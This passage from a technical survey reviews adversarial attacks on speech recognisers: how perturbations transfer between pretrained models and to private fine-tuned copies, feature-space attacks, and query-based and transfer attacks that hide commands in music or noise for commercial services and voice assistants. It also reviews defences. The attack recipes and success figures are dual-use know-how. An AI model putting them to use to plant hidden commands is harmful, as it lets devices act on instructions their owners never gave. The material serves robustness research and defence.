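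A score of 6–8% is about one correct word in 12 to 17, which two unrelated sentences might share by chance. The attack therefore gave almost no control over what the four models without pretraining transcribed, though it still ruined their transcripts, with an untargeted success rate of 63–91%. Pretraining determined whether the attack produced the attacker's chosen transcript or just a wrong one.

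### Removing the pretraining

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT have more in common than pretraining. As recognisers, neither uses MFCCs or recurrent layers, two of the six factors that Abdullah and colleagues blamed for poor transfer. They also share most of their design, so their architecture could explain why attacks transfer between them just as well as pretraining does.

To separate the effects of pretraining and model design, Olivier and colleagues compared pretrained wav2vec 2.0 models with models of the same design trained from scratch on transcribed speech. Targeted attacks transferred between the pretrained models but not without pretraining. They described pretraining as the main cause of the vulnerability in the 2022 abstract, but as "a major cause" in the 2023 workshop version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*. The later wording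 is safer.

One reason for caution is that the models trained from scratch in the ablation were far less accurate than they could have been. Baevski and colleagues had trained a LARGE wav2vec 2.0 network without pretraining to a WER of 2.1% on clean speech, again with a language model. An inaccurate recogniser might respond to a perturbation differently from other models simply because it has learned less about speech.

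Olivier and Raj's earlier results suggest that accuracy is not the main factor in transfer. The least accurate of their seven recognisers, with a WER of 6.3%, was a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on only 100 hours of transcribed speech. Transferred attacks also worked best on this model, with a WER of 48% measured against the attacker's target. The surrogate started from the same pretrained model, which must have helped. But for two LSTM recognisers that shared an entire encoder and had no pretraining, the WER against the target only fell to 86%.

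### Do pretrained models share more features?

Olivier and colleagues explain the result by feature overlap. A network bases its output on many patterns in the sound, some of which mean nothing to a listener. An attack alters these patterns, and it transfers only if the victim network relies on the same ones. A network trained on transcripts can ignore anything that doesn't help it choose letters, so two such networks can learn different patterns. Hsu and colleagues argue that pretraining forces a network to represent the entire input signal, which requires much more information. Two networks that must both capture nearly the whole signal are likely to share more patterns.

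If this is right, transfer shouldn't require shared weights. Olivier and Raj found that perturbations transferred between BASE and LARGE versions of wav2vec 2.0, which differ in size and started from different weights. From LARGE to BASE, the WER against the target was 63%, well below the 86–108% between recognisers without pretraining.

In the other direction, however, it was 91%, hardly better than no transfer. Overlap is the same in both directions, so overlap alone cannot explain the difference. A larger network may rely on most of the smaller one's patterns and many others. An attack on LARGE would then have to alter most of the patterns BASE uses, while an attack on BASE would leave many of LARGE's patterns unchanged. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not measure which patterns either network used.

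Another of their experiments fits the shared-feature explanation less well. They attacked the pretrained BASE network before it had learned any transcripts, pushing its internal representation of each recording as far as possible from the original. If BASE and LARGE shared most of their features, this should have damaged LARGE too. But at 30 dB, LARGE's WER rose only from 2.9% to 3.4%. At 20 dB it reached 10%, while the two LSTM recognisers reached 23%. Some of that gap may reflect LARGE's better resistance to noise of any kind. Still, the features seem to overlap only partly, and an attack that only maximises the change in one network can miss the shared ones.

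Shared training labels could also explain the high transfer between HuBERT's LARGE and X-LARGE versions. Hsu and colleagues trained both on the same cluster labels, which came from a smaller HuBERT model. Two networks that learn to predict identical labels will probably share features whether or not self-supervised training produces overlap in general. Transfer between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT is better evidence of general overlap, because their training targets differ.

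### The effect of the pretraining audio

The pretraining audio seems to explain the drop from 50–81% to about 20%. The usual sources, LibriSpeech and the much larger Libri-Light, both consist of audiobooks that volunteers read for LibriVox. Models pretrained on them have learned from the same kind of speech, and often the same recordings.

Training on similar audio is not enough for attacks to transfer. Olivier and Raj's LSTMs and Transformers were trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech as their wav2vec 2.0 models, but without pretraining, and attacks targeting chosen phrases did not transfer between them. The training method therefore matters too.

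The reverse claim, that the data matter when the method stays the same, depends heavily on the two models that scored about 20%, and the pretraining data listed for one of them is doubtful. Olivier and colleagues list it as pretrained on Common Voice but do not name the model. A likely candidate is SpeechBrain's *wav2vec 2.0 with CTC trained on CommonVoice English (No LM)* (2021). Its developers describe it as "pretrained on CommonVoice", but they started from a wav2vec 2.0 network already pretrained on LibriVox audiobooks and used Common Voice only to fine-tune it on transcribed speech.

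If this was the victim, it was pretrained on the same kind of audio as the models that scored 50–81%, so its low score must have another cause. Possible causes include the Common Voice transcripts, the two extra layers that SpeechBrain added, and the output of word pieces instead of single characters. An attack could then fail because of what the victim's developers did after pretraining, even if the attacker is familiar with the pretraining.

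### Aiming at low-level sound

Jin, Su and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, use a pretrained model in a different way. Their surrogate recogniser is DeepSpeech 2, which has no self-supervised pretraining. They add a second loss that compares the altered recording with a real recording of the target phrase, inside a self-supervised speech model:

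L = L_attack + 180 × (1 − sim(E(x + δ), E(x_t)))

E is the output of one layer of the speech model, and x_t is the recording of the target phrase. The second term pulls the layer's representation of the altered sound towards its representation of real speech.

They added this term to three existing attacks and tested 200 LibriSpeech recordings on Whisper's large-v3 version and two commercial services. An attack succeeded if more than half the characters differed from the original text, so the scores don't show whether the target phrase came through. These are the results on Whisper:

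| Attack | Success without the term | Success with it | SNR without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's | 29.5% | 60.0% | 8.8 and 8.8 dB |
| Version made for playback in a room | 38.5% | 60.0% | 7.6 and 8.1 dB |
| Faster version (FAAG) | 10.5% | 42.0% | 15.0 and 13.1 dB |

Louder noise may explain part of the gain for FAAG, but not for the other two. All the recordings were noisy, though. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.8 dB, the perturbation's average amplitude is 36% of the speech's.

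The attack succeeded less often as Jin and colleagues took E from deeper layers, which suggests that different recognisers overlap most in how they represent basic properties of sound and less in the abstract features built from them. Of the three speech models they tried, the self-supervised model WavLM worked best, ahead of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Adding any second network also gives the attack two surrogates, which usually helps transfer, but that doesn't explain why the lower layers did better.

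### From wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT, but not to Whisper

*Hearing the Unspoken* tests transfer with an untargeted attack on live speech. The attacker listens to the first one to four seconds of a sentence, and a large language model predicts the next words. A separate network uses the sound and the prediction to generate a three-second perturbation at 20 dB, up to a second later. The researchers train this generator on one recogniser and test it unchanged on another.

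The generator raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0, the model it was trained against, from 2% to as much as 36%. White noise at the same level had almost no effect. The same generator's perturbations raised HuBERT's WER from 2% to as much as 19%. A generator trained against HuBERT raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 to at most 12%.

A universal perturbation optimised on wav2vec 2.0 also transferred to HuBERT, giving it an average WER of 8.5%, compared with 11.3% for the generator. Much of the transfer therefore comes from a weakness both models have on speech in general.

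None of these attacks worked against the small version of Whisper. Its WER was about 4% on clean speech and between 4.1% and 5.3% under attack, whether the surrogate was wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT. The median WER was 0% in the three seconds that the perturbation covered.

*Hearing the Unspoken* attributes the failure to Whisper's architecture. Its decoder can use the surrounding words to correct damaged sound, its encoder has access to the clean speech on both sides of the perturbation, and its input is a log-mel spectrogram rather than a raw waveform. But Whisper also lacks self-supervised pretraining, and the experiment includes no CTC recogniser trained only on transcribed speech, so the results don't show whether the architecture or the lack of pretraining made the difference.

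Other results suggest that a lack of pretraining alone does not protect a model from untargeted attacks. Olivier and colleagues badly damaged the transcripts of four models without pretraining, using perturbations 10 dB quieter, though their attack had the advantage of covering the whole recording and optimising each perturbation separately. Jin and colleagues disrupted a larger Whisper model, but with much louder noise. Whisper probably resists small perturbations made for CTC models better than most recognisers do, partly because of its decoder and its 680,000 hours of training data.

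The generator's training recordings mattered less than the choice of victim model. Against wav2vec 2.0 on LibriSpeech, with four seconds of speech as input, the median increase in WER was 11 percentage points for a generator trained on Common Voice and 16 for one trained on LibriSpeech. With one second of input, the increases were 18 and 33 points, a wider gap.

### Which model makes the better surrogate?

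In 2022 experiments, Olivier and colleagues found that attacks built on HuBERT transferred better than those built on wav2vec 2.0. *Hearing the Unspoken* reports the opposite and suggests a reason. wav2vec 2.0 learns to tell sound units apart, which may produce features that simple boundaries can separate and that other models share. HuBERT learns one particular set of clusters, so an attack on it may exploit peculiarities of those clusters. *Hearing the Unspoken* does not test this explanation, which conflicts with the 2022 results.

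The advantage of wav2vec 2.0 is also smaller than the average WERs suggest. Across 12 combinations of listening time and delay, attacks transferred from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT gave an average WER of 11.3%, compared with 8.4% in the other direction, but wav2vec 2.0 was ahead in only eight of the 12. The HuBERT generator was weaker even on HuBERT itself, so it is fairer to compare how much of the damage carried over. Of the extra errors that each generator caused on its own surrogate, about 48% carried over from wav2vec 2.0 and 37% from HuBERT. One combination accounts for much of this difference, and without it the figures are 47% and 41%. Each result comes from a single training run, so a gap of that size could be chance.

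The two directions also have different victims, so a higher WER from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT could mean that wav2vec 2.0 is a good surrogate or that HuBERT is vulnerable. Whisper was the only victim that both generators attacked, and its average WERs were almost identical, at 4.37% and 4.39%, because neither attack worked.

The 2022 comparison has a different bias, towards HuBERT as a surrogate, because its victims included HuBERT X-LARGE, which learned from the same labels as HuBERT LARGE. Olivier and colleagues also measured progress towards a chosen sentence, while *Hearing the Unspoken* counted errors of any kind, so the better surrogate for producing a chosen sentence could be the worse one for causing errors. Researchers could settle the question by running the same attack from both surrogates on a victim related to neither, such as Data2Vec, and scoring both the errors and the target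 words.

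## Transfer from public models to fine-tuned copies and across Whisper sizes

Whisper is robust to background noise and unfamiliar kinds of recording, but Olivier and Raj attacked it directly in 2022 and found that this robustness did not extend to adversarial perturbations. Perturbations at signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) of 35–45 dB, with an average amplitude of 0.6–1.8% of the speech's, could ruin Whisper's transcript or replace it with a chosen sentence. The multilingual versions are also vulnerable because the decoder starts by choosing a language, and an attacker who makes it choose wrongly can easily degrade the transcript.

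Prescott and colleagues' later test on Whisper's base version, described earlier, showed the same contrast between optimised and random noise.

These attacks need Whisper's parameters, which anyone can download. However, many organisations run a public model that they have trained further on their own recordings (fine-tuned), and they keep the new weights secret.

### Attacking a private copy through the public model

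*TransferBreaker* tests whether keeping a fine-tuned copy private protects it from attack. The attacker has the public base model, never queries the private one, and aims to cause errors of any kind. The attack uses projected gradient ascent on the base model, which repeatedly changes the audio to raise the loss for the correct transcript and cuts back any change that exceeds a limit ε. Each of the 50 steps takes the directions of earlier steps into account, and the step size halves whenever the loss has not improved for ten steps.

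The limit depends on the average power P of the recording:

ε = √(P / 10^2.7) ≈ 0.045 √P

No sample of the perturbation can exceed about 4.5% of the speech's root-mean-square level. This keeps the SNR at 27 dB or higher, so the speech has at least 500 times the energy of the perturbation. A quieter recording gets a proportionally quieter perturbation.

The researchers fine-tuned four multilingual models on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic from Common Voice. One of them, MMS-1B, is a CTC model from a family that covers over 1,000 languages. The table gives the word error rate (WER) averaged over the three languages.

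| Model | Private copy, clean speech | Private copy, attacked | Base model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15.6% | 93.4% | 143.4% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 15.7% | 83.4% | 148.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (large, multilingual) | 18.3% | 100.4% | 114.7% |
| MMS-1B | 15.9% | 93.1% | 137.4% |
| Average | 16.4% | 92.6% | 136.0% |

*TransferBreaker* describes this as nearly as effective as a white-box attack on the copy. Its white-box tests cover only copies with a defence, so the closest available comparison is with the base models. On average, the attack added about 112 percentage points to a base model's WER and 76 points to its copy's. About two thirds of the increase therefore transferred to the copy, and nearly all of it did for wav2vec 2.0.

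On the Polish copies of three of the models, the attack raised the WER by 74–77 points. Babble noise at 15 dB raised it by only 3–10 points, although the noise has about 16 times the energy that the attack is allowed to use.

Whisper and CTC models make different kinds of errors. Whisper's decoder often repeats itself or produces fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late became a subtitle credit followed by "thank you for watching" in Portuguese. Someone reading only the transcript could not tell that anything had gone wrong. CTC models tend to break words into malformed pieces. One three-word Polish phrase came out as five fragments, giving a WER of 167% even though many of the letters were right. Such correct letters are part of the reason the copies' average character error rate under attack was only 48.3%.

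More fine-tuning did little to protect the models from attack. The researchers trained Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament and attacked them at intervals during training. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, WER on clean speech fell steadily, but WER under attack fell by only 4–5 points, to about 82%. The models went through this data only once, and 1,000 hours is about 0.15% of the 680,000 hours used to train the original Whisper. The result covers the amounts of data most organisations have, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect from much longer training.

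### Why a copy inherits weaknesses

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a simple estimate of how far an attack will transfer. If the total energy of the perturbation is limited, the attacker's best small change points along the surrogate's gradient. The victim's loss then rises by approximately

ε × |g_v| × cos θ

Here ε is the size of the perturbation, g_v is the victim's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The attack works as well as a white-box one when the gradients point the same way (cos θ = 1), and has no effect beyond what the approximation leaves out when they are at right angles. A victim with large gradients is also easier to damage, whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

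With a limit on each sample, as in *TransferBreaker*, the attacker moves every sample by ε in the direction given by the sign of the base model's gradient. Here is an invented example with four samples:

| Sample | Base model's gradient | Change to the sample | Copy's gradient | Effect on the copy's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +ε | 2 | +2ε |
| 2 | −2 | −ε | −1 | +1ε |
| 3 | 1 | +ε | −1 | −1ε |
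| 4 | −4 | −ε | −3 | +3ε |

The copy's loss rises by 5ε. An attacker with the copy's gradient could have raised it by 7ε, so the transferred attack is 71% as effective, even though one of the four signs was wrong. For two unrelated models, the signs would agree about half the time and the effects would mostly cancel.

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so before the first update the two models have identical gradients and any attack works equally well on both. Each update changes the weights a little, and the attack keeps working as long as the gradients remain similar enough. Two recognisers trained from different random weights do not start with this similarity.

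*TransferBreaker* uses this reasoning to explain its results but does not report the angle between the gradients of a base model and its copy. The estimate is also exact only for tiny perturbations. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) measured gradients on pairs of image models and found that they were often poorly aligned. They could diverge further after the first few steps of an attack. A 50-step attack on a base model could lose some of its effect on the copy for the same reason.

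An experiment with images comes closer to isolating the effect of the shared weights. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trained one network on a set of handwritten digits (MNIST) and attacked a second network that recognised another set (USPS). The two networks had the same design, and only the starting weights of the second varied. With a perturbation of up to a sixteenth of the full brightness range, the second network's accuracy was:

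- over 80% if it had started from random weights,
- 70.6% if both networks had started from a third one, trained on photographs of house numbers,
- 17.5% if it had started from the weights of the network used for the attack.

A copy was therefore much more vulnerable to an attack built on its parent than to one built on another copy of the same parent, at least on this task. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks transferred better when the two sets of images were more alike. But fine-tuning made networks more resistant to a one-step white-box attack than training from scratch did.

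*As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) reports that systems built on large vision models also inherit their weaknesses, in tasks such as captioning images and answering questions about them. Attacks crafted on a surrogate model sometimes did more harm when its design differed from the victim's than when it matched. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) makes a similar argument for models that analyse electrical recordings of the brain, and points out that one weakness in a public model can affect many systems built on it.

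### Training a copy to resist

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer makes perturbations during training and teaches the model to transcribe the altered recordings correctly. Earlier work on speech achieved moderate gains. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022) combined adversarial training with a network that removes noise before a hybrid recogniser transcribes the audio. The best version lowered WER under a seven-step attack by an average of 22.3 points and raised WER on clean speech by only about 1.2 points. *MIXPGD* (2023) combined losses that use the correct transcript with losses that do not, and lowered WER against a 20-step attack by 4.1% compared with ordinary adversarial training. However, its perturbation limit was only 0.00004, which is little more than one step on the 16-bit scale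 if samples run from −1 to 1.

Standard adversarial training uses perturbations made against the model's current weights. In *TransferBreaker*, it reduced the copies' average WER under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%. In the four-sample example, standard adversarial training tries to reduce the 7ε that the strongest attack could add to the loss. An attacker who has only the base model can add just 5ε, so a developer worried only about that attacker can focus on reducing those 5ε.

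The defence, also called TransferBreaker, follows this idea and has three parts:

- **Perturbations for the base model.** The copy trains on recordings altered to mislead the public model, which stays fixed.
- **Stable internal representations.** A penalty applies when the copy's encoder output for an altered recording differs from the base model's encoder output for the clean one. Because the base model is frozen, the copy cannot satisfy the penalty by giving every recording the same representation.
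- **Mixed gradients.** Some training perturbations follow a weighted sum of both models' gradients. The copy's share rises from 5% at the first step to 50% at the tenth and last, which favours perturbations that work on both.

The training loss is the sum of the loss on clean speech, 4 times the loss on altered speech, and 2.5 times the penalty on the encoder output. Each altered recording uses a base-model perturbation or a mixed one, with equal probability. The training perturbations have a looser limit of 22 dB, which allows about three times as much energy as the limit in the tests.

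Averaged over all models and languages, the defence reduced the WER under attack to 27.8%. On clean speech, the WER was 18.9%, compared with 16.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 20.3% after standard adversarial training. The defended copies' clean-speech WER is therefore 2.5 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuned copies, but still lower than that of the base models, which averaged 24.5%.

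Training also takes longer, though transcription is no slower. One pass through 30 hours of Polish speech took Whisper medium 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.9 hours with standard adversarial training and 5.2 hours with the full defence.

Cleaning the audio before transcription worked less well. For the Polish copy of Whisper medium, a standard noise-removal network left the WER under attack at 64.2%. A diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it, lowered it to 51.8% but raised the WER on clean speech from 9.6% to 23.1%.

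### An attacker who knows the defence

An informed attacker can apply the same defence to the base model, using different recordings, and build the attack on the result. The researchers did this with audiobooks from Multilingual LibriSpeech. These are the results for the Polish copy of Whisper medium:

| Fine-tuning method | Clean speech | Attack built on the base model | Attack built on a defended surrogate |
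|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model perturbations only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% |
| With stable representations | 10.8% | 19.5% | 56.6% |
| With mixed gradients | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.8% |
| All three parts | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

Mixed gradients improve protection against the informed attacker but weaken it against the simpler attacker, so a developer who expects only attacks built on the public model would do better without them.

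Across three models in Polish and Portuguese, the full defence had an average WER of 15.8% on clean speech, 24.0% under the base-model attack and 43.1% under the informed attack. Standard adversarial training had a WER of 45.0% under the informed attack. The 1.9-point difference comes from single training runs without error bars, so the two methods may be about equally good against that attack. TransferBreaker's large advantage is against attackers who use the public model unchanged.

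An attacker who also has the private training data does better. Attacks built on a surrogate that differed from the copy only in its random seed raised the WER to 45–53% on Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0, and attacks built on the copy's own parameters raised it to 55–61%. In the DeepSpeech experiments, attacks never produced a chosen phrase on a copy with another seed. Here, the attack only has to cause errors, and the surrogate shares its pretrained starting weights with the copy.

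*TransferBreaker* does not test targeted attacks. A copy that gets nearly every word wrong might still never output an attacker's chosen sentence, as happened with several transferred attacks in earlier sections.

### Changing speech features and rebuilding the sound

All of these defences train against small changes to the waveform. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, avoid such changes by altering an internal description of the speech and generating new audio from it. They use WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, and a vocoder, a network that turns speech features into sound:

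1. WavLM converts the recording into a sequence of feature vectors q.
2. The attack adds a perturbation δ to the features, with an overall size of at most 10% of q's.
3. The vocoder turns the altered features into a new recording.
4. The small version of Whisper transcribes the result, and the gradient of its loss passes back through the recogniser and the vocoder to update δ.

The loss also penalises energy above 6,000 Hz and abrupt changes between neighbouring frames. Each recording takes 50 steps and about ten seconds on one graphics card.

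Żelasko and colleagues had previously used a vocoder as a defence, passing incoming audio through it before recognition. When they attacked the vocoder and the recogniser together, the output still had a high WER against the attacker's target phrase. The feature attack includes the vocoder in its search from the start, so the optimiser keeps only changes that survive resynthesis.

Liao and colleagues built all their English attacks on Whisper small, using 999 LibriSpeech recordings, and tried the same files on other models. The attacks raised the WER to 75.4% on Whisper small, 53.0% on Whisper large, 42.1% on a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser and 39.8% on a HuBERT recogniser. On the other models, the method beat the strongest competing attack by an average of 26.6 points. By contrast, the segments that mute Whisper hardly ever worked on another size of the model, and the perturbations that *Hearing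 the Unspoken* made for CTC models had no real effect on Whisper small.

One possible reason is that WavLM's features describe speech sounds that every recogniser needs, while changes to individual samples can exploit quirks of one network. WavLM also shares self-supervised pretraining with wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but that can't explain the result on Whisper large, which was the most affected of the three.

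The difference was largest against adversarially trained versions of Whisper small:

| Whisper small | No attack | Projected gradient ascent | Strongest gradient-based rival | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training | 5.7% | 8.7% | 30.3% | 71.3% |
| AudioPure (diffusion model) | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 70.9% |
| WaveGuard's transformations | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |

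Adversarial training almost stopped the plain gradient attack but barely affected the feature attack. With WaveGuard's transformations, however, the feature attack was hardly better than the strongest competing attack.

The vocoder alone does not explain the errors on Whisper small. When Liao and colleagues removed the loss term designed to cause mistakes, the resynthesised recordings had a WER of 6.6%. They do not report a similar check for the CTC models, which may cope less well with resynthesised speech. They also do not report a test with random feature changes of the same size.

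The attack also worked over the air. The researchers played 100 altered recordings of three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones facing it. The WER was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered recordings played the same way. They tested only a few devices and indoor conditions.

### Whether the change is still small

In the listening study, ten volunteers judged 86% of pairs of clean and altered clips indistinguishable, and noticed no significant distortion in 92% of altered clips played alone. Their transcripts had a WER of 5.5%, so the words remained clear. The study reports no results for pairs of identical clips or for clean clips played alone, so the 8% of altered clips flagged as distorted may include false alarms, like those in Qin and colleagues' study. Automatic quality scores fell only slightly, for example from 3.71 to 3.53 on NISQA.

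By these measures, the change is small to a listener, and by design it is also small in WavLM's features. The waveform may still change a lot, because a vocoder generates every sample anew and can shift the phase of the sound without an audible difference. Liao and colleagues did not limit the difference between the waveforms or report SNR, since they consider such figures meaningless for comparing different kinds of attacks. They instead required every attack to score at least 2.5 on three automatic quality measures.

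The feature attack therefore falls outside the usual definition of an adversarial perturbation as a small signal added to a recording. Adversarial training is meant to protect only against changes within a waveform limit, so the attack's success does not contradict the results for that defence. It shows that a recogniser can pass those tests and still fail on speech that people find clear and natural. TransferBreaker also trains on waveform changes. Its penalty on the encoder output might give some protection against the feature attack, but neither team tested the two together.

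## Attacks on commercial speech services

Companies such as Google, Amazon and Alibaba sell transcription without disclosing which model they use, and they can replace it without notice. An attacker therefore doesn't know which model to study, whereas one who targets a private fine-tuned copy can study the public model it came from. A customer sends audio and receives text, sometimes with a confidence score.

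Even two products from the same company may behave differently. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) found that Amazon's transcription service misheard some ordinary synthetic speech that Amazon's Echo speaker always understood. They suspect the two products use different models, or the Echo has a lower threshold for accepting a command.

If a service returns only text, an attacker learns little more from each query than whether the service transcribed the target phrase. An early attack that treated DeepSpeech as a black box needed about 300,000 queries per clip, even with access to the model's scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues estimate in *When Evil Calls* (2022) that this many queries for a ten-second clip could cost up to $1,200 at Google's prices. Services also limit the number of queries.

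Audio sent over a call passes through lossy compression, noise suppression and filters. Lost packets and adaptive coding can make the same file sound slightly different each time.

### A locally trained substitute

Chen and colleagues trained a small local model to imitate a service on a few phrases. They synthesised the phrases in several voices, varied the recordings and sent them to the service. The training data combined ordinary speech with the recordings that the service transcribed correctly. They then hid each command in a song by optimising the perturbation alternately on the small model and on a larger Kaldi model unrelated to the service.

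Each substitute model took about 1,500 queries and covered ten commands. In October 2019, the attack produced at least one working clip for every command on two Google models and on Microsoft's and IBM's services, but for only four commands on Amazon's. When the researchers played clips through a loudspeaker, 49 of 50 commands worked, compared with 13 of 50 for a version of the attack without a substitute model.

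The substitute model was not enough by itself. A larger one, trained with 5,100 queries, produced a working clip for only one of four commands on a Google model. Two local models trained without any data from the service did no better.

The 98% over-the-air success rate is the share of commands for which a clip made the device carry out the command at least twice in up to 30 plays, so it does not measure how often a clip works when played. For 38 of the 50 commands, the clip worked in more than a third of plays. The 1,500 queries cover only the training. The total is higher because the researchers also submitted finished clips to the services to see which ones worked.

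### Optimising through an internet call

Liu and colleagues built an attack called TAINT for video calls. It needs no substitute and uses only the returned text. If S is the service's transcript, H is the effect of the call and t is the command, the problem is

minimise |δ| subject to S(H(x + δ)) = t

TAINT starts with a clip that already works, in which a synthetic voice speaks the command over a noise such as a passing aeroplane, and tries to make the added sound quieter without losing the command. It makes small random changes to the shape of the perturbation, keeping its overall size the same, and checks whether the command is still recognised after each one. If it is, the perturbation can probably be made smaller in that direction. TAINT estimates a rough gradient from many of these yes-or-no results. Random noise in the call makes some results misleading, so TAINT combines each gradient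 estimate with earlier ones.

All ten TAINT clips worked on each of four services (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM) through each of five conferencing programs, with at most 1,500 queries per clip. An older query-based attack also succeeded through Zoom, but it used 30,000 queries and its signal-to-noise ratio was only 9.4 dB, compared with 16.0 dB for TAINT. When Liu and colleagues tried the *Devil's Whisper* method through Zoom, none of its ten clips worked.

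At the price used for the $1,200 estimate, 1,500 queries would cost about $6 and take roughly an hour, since each sends a clip of two or three seconds through the call. But the $6 pays for a single clip, whereas one of Chen and colleagues' substitutes covers ten commands.

Conditions during the call affected how often the clips worked. On a very poor connection, only half still worked on Microsoft's service. When another participant was talking, only one of ten clips worked on Google Assistant at the first attempt, but all ten worked within ten attempts.

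### Transfer without queries

Fang and colleagues' attack, which transferred to 16 open-source recognisers, also worked on services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. It succeeded for ten commands and then for another 20, and building the clips required no queries to the services. Carlini and Wagner's attack failed for all ten commands on every service. Four surrogates gave the best result, but the average success rate was 81% even with one. This fits the idea that starting from a quiet spoken command accounts for much of the attack's success.

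The reported success rate is 100%, but a command counted as a success if at least one clip worked. On Siri and Alexa, an average of 6.6 clips out of ten worked within three plays. An attacker who can't query the target can't find out in advance which clips will work, and a clip chosen at random would succeed about two times in three.

Transfer also weakens the defence of checking a recording with a second recogniser, which looked promising against the segments that mute Whisper. Fang and colleagues tested a detector that compares the transcripts of two, three or four recognisers, and all ten commands evaded it.

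| | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases per service | 10 | 10 | 10, then 20 more |
| Queries | About 1,500 per substitute | Up to 1,500 per clip | None while building clips |
| Success on a service | Command transcribed from at least one clip | Share of clips transcribed as the command | Exact command from at least one clip |
| Mean SNR on services | 9.4–13.4 dB | 9.9–18.4 dB | 21.9 dB for the first ten phrases |
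| Command recognised after two hearings | 1.4% | 0% | 3.7% on a loudspeaker, 22.6% on headphones |

The last row can't be used to rank the attacks, because the studies used different clips and equipment. Chen and colleagues also counted a command as recognised when a listener identified more than half of its words.

Listeners often noticed that something was wrong even when they couldn't make out the command. Only 17.5% of Chen and colleagues' listeners took the altered songs for normal music, and 66% heard noise. In Fang and colleagues' loudspeaker test, 13% of responses to the altered songs were "normal", compared with 93% for the original songs. TAINT was less noticeable, probably because its carriers were already noises, and 33–69% of responses described its clips as normal environmental noise.

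The demonstration page for *Devil's Whisper* warns that the hidden commands are easier to understand once a visitor has read them, and suggests playing the clips to people who don't know about the research.

### Choosing a sound to cover the command

The masked attacks on Lingvo and Kaldi started from a fixed recording and shaped the perturbation so that the recording would mask it. In *Disappeared Command*, Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022) instead first find a perturbation that a local Mandarin recogniser transcribes as the command without any background sound, then search for music that hides it. They argue that background sound contains mostly irrelevant information, which can interfere with transfer to an unknown model.

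TAINT uses a related idea when it chooses a noise to carry the spoken command. It picks the sound s with the smallest value of

Σ max(p(t, k) − θ_s(t, k), 0)

where p is the level of the command at time t and frequency k, and θ_s is the masking threshold of the candidate sound. Qin and colleagues used a similar sum, but they held θ fixed and changed the perturbation. In the earlier example, a 60 dB component exceeded the threshold by 6.2 dB. Their method tries to remove that excess, which may weaken the attack. A search over covering sounds can leave the component alone and look for music that hides 60 dB at that frequency.

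Xu and colleagues' clips succeeded 81.57% of the time without masking music and 69.27% with it on commercial interfaces from iFlytek, Tencent and Baidu. If both figures cover the same set of clips, the music reduced the number of successes by about 15%. The recogniser, like the listener, must separate the command from the music. Most volunteers could not hear the command clearly, even when they could adjust the volume.

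This method works only if the attacker controls what people hear, for example in a video. It can't hide a command under speech that someone else has already recorded.

*Hearing Without Noticing?* (2026) combines a search for suitable music with a loss function that accounts for listeners' attention. In its study of 200 people, 55.6% perceived the clips played over the air as benign, an improvement of more than 20% over existing methods. The paper reports tests on five commercial services and three voice assistants. It describes its music selection as the first of its kind, although Xu and colleagues searched for masking music in 2022.

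### Keeping private calls out of transcripts

A caller may want to perturb their speech to stop a service from transcribing a conversation, which was also the purpose of the Kenansville attack. *Whispering Under the Eaves* describes AudioShield, a program that alters speech between the microphone and the calling software. The perturbation has to work on words the caller has not yet spoken and on a recogniser the caller knows nothing about.

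AudioShield therefore adds a universal perturbation to an internal description of the speech instead of the waveform:

x′ = D(E(x) + δ)

E is the encoder of a speech synthesis network, and D is its decoder, which generates new audio. The researchers trained the perturbation δ on DeepSpeech 2 to produce a fixed phrase, but when they used it, they counted any transcript with a character error rate of at least 50% as a success.

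With "open the door" as the training phrase, AudioShield succeeded on 91% of clips on Google's service, 78% on Amazon's, 80% on iFlytek's and 81% on Alibaba's. Error rates on the original speech were only 3–4%. Success on iFlytek varied with the training phrase, averaging 71% across ten phrases and falling to 56% with the worst. The researchers excluded clips for which a service returned nothing. An empty transcript also protects privacy, so the figures may understate the protection.

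AudioShield lowered the speech's automatic NISQA quality score from 3.99 to 2.45. In a listening test, 49 people rated the altered speech 2.91 out of 5, clearly better than the 1.16 to 1.56 for speech with older universal perturbations. In a Zoom test, AudioShield succeeded 80% of the time and 36 listeners rated it 3.61. These ratings don't measure how many words the other person understood. In a separate real-time test, the processing took 409 milliseconds, a delay that callers might well notice.

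Protecting a caller's privacy is harder than making a single command succeed. The caller can't see which sentences were transcribed correctly, and a transcript with half its characters wrong may still contain a name or an address. An eavesdropper who keeps the recording can also try again later with a better recogniser. Results varied between speakers, with average success rates of 84%, 75% and 68% for the three people in one set of tests.

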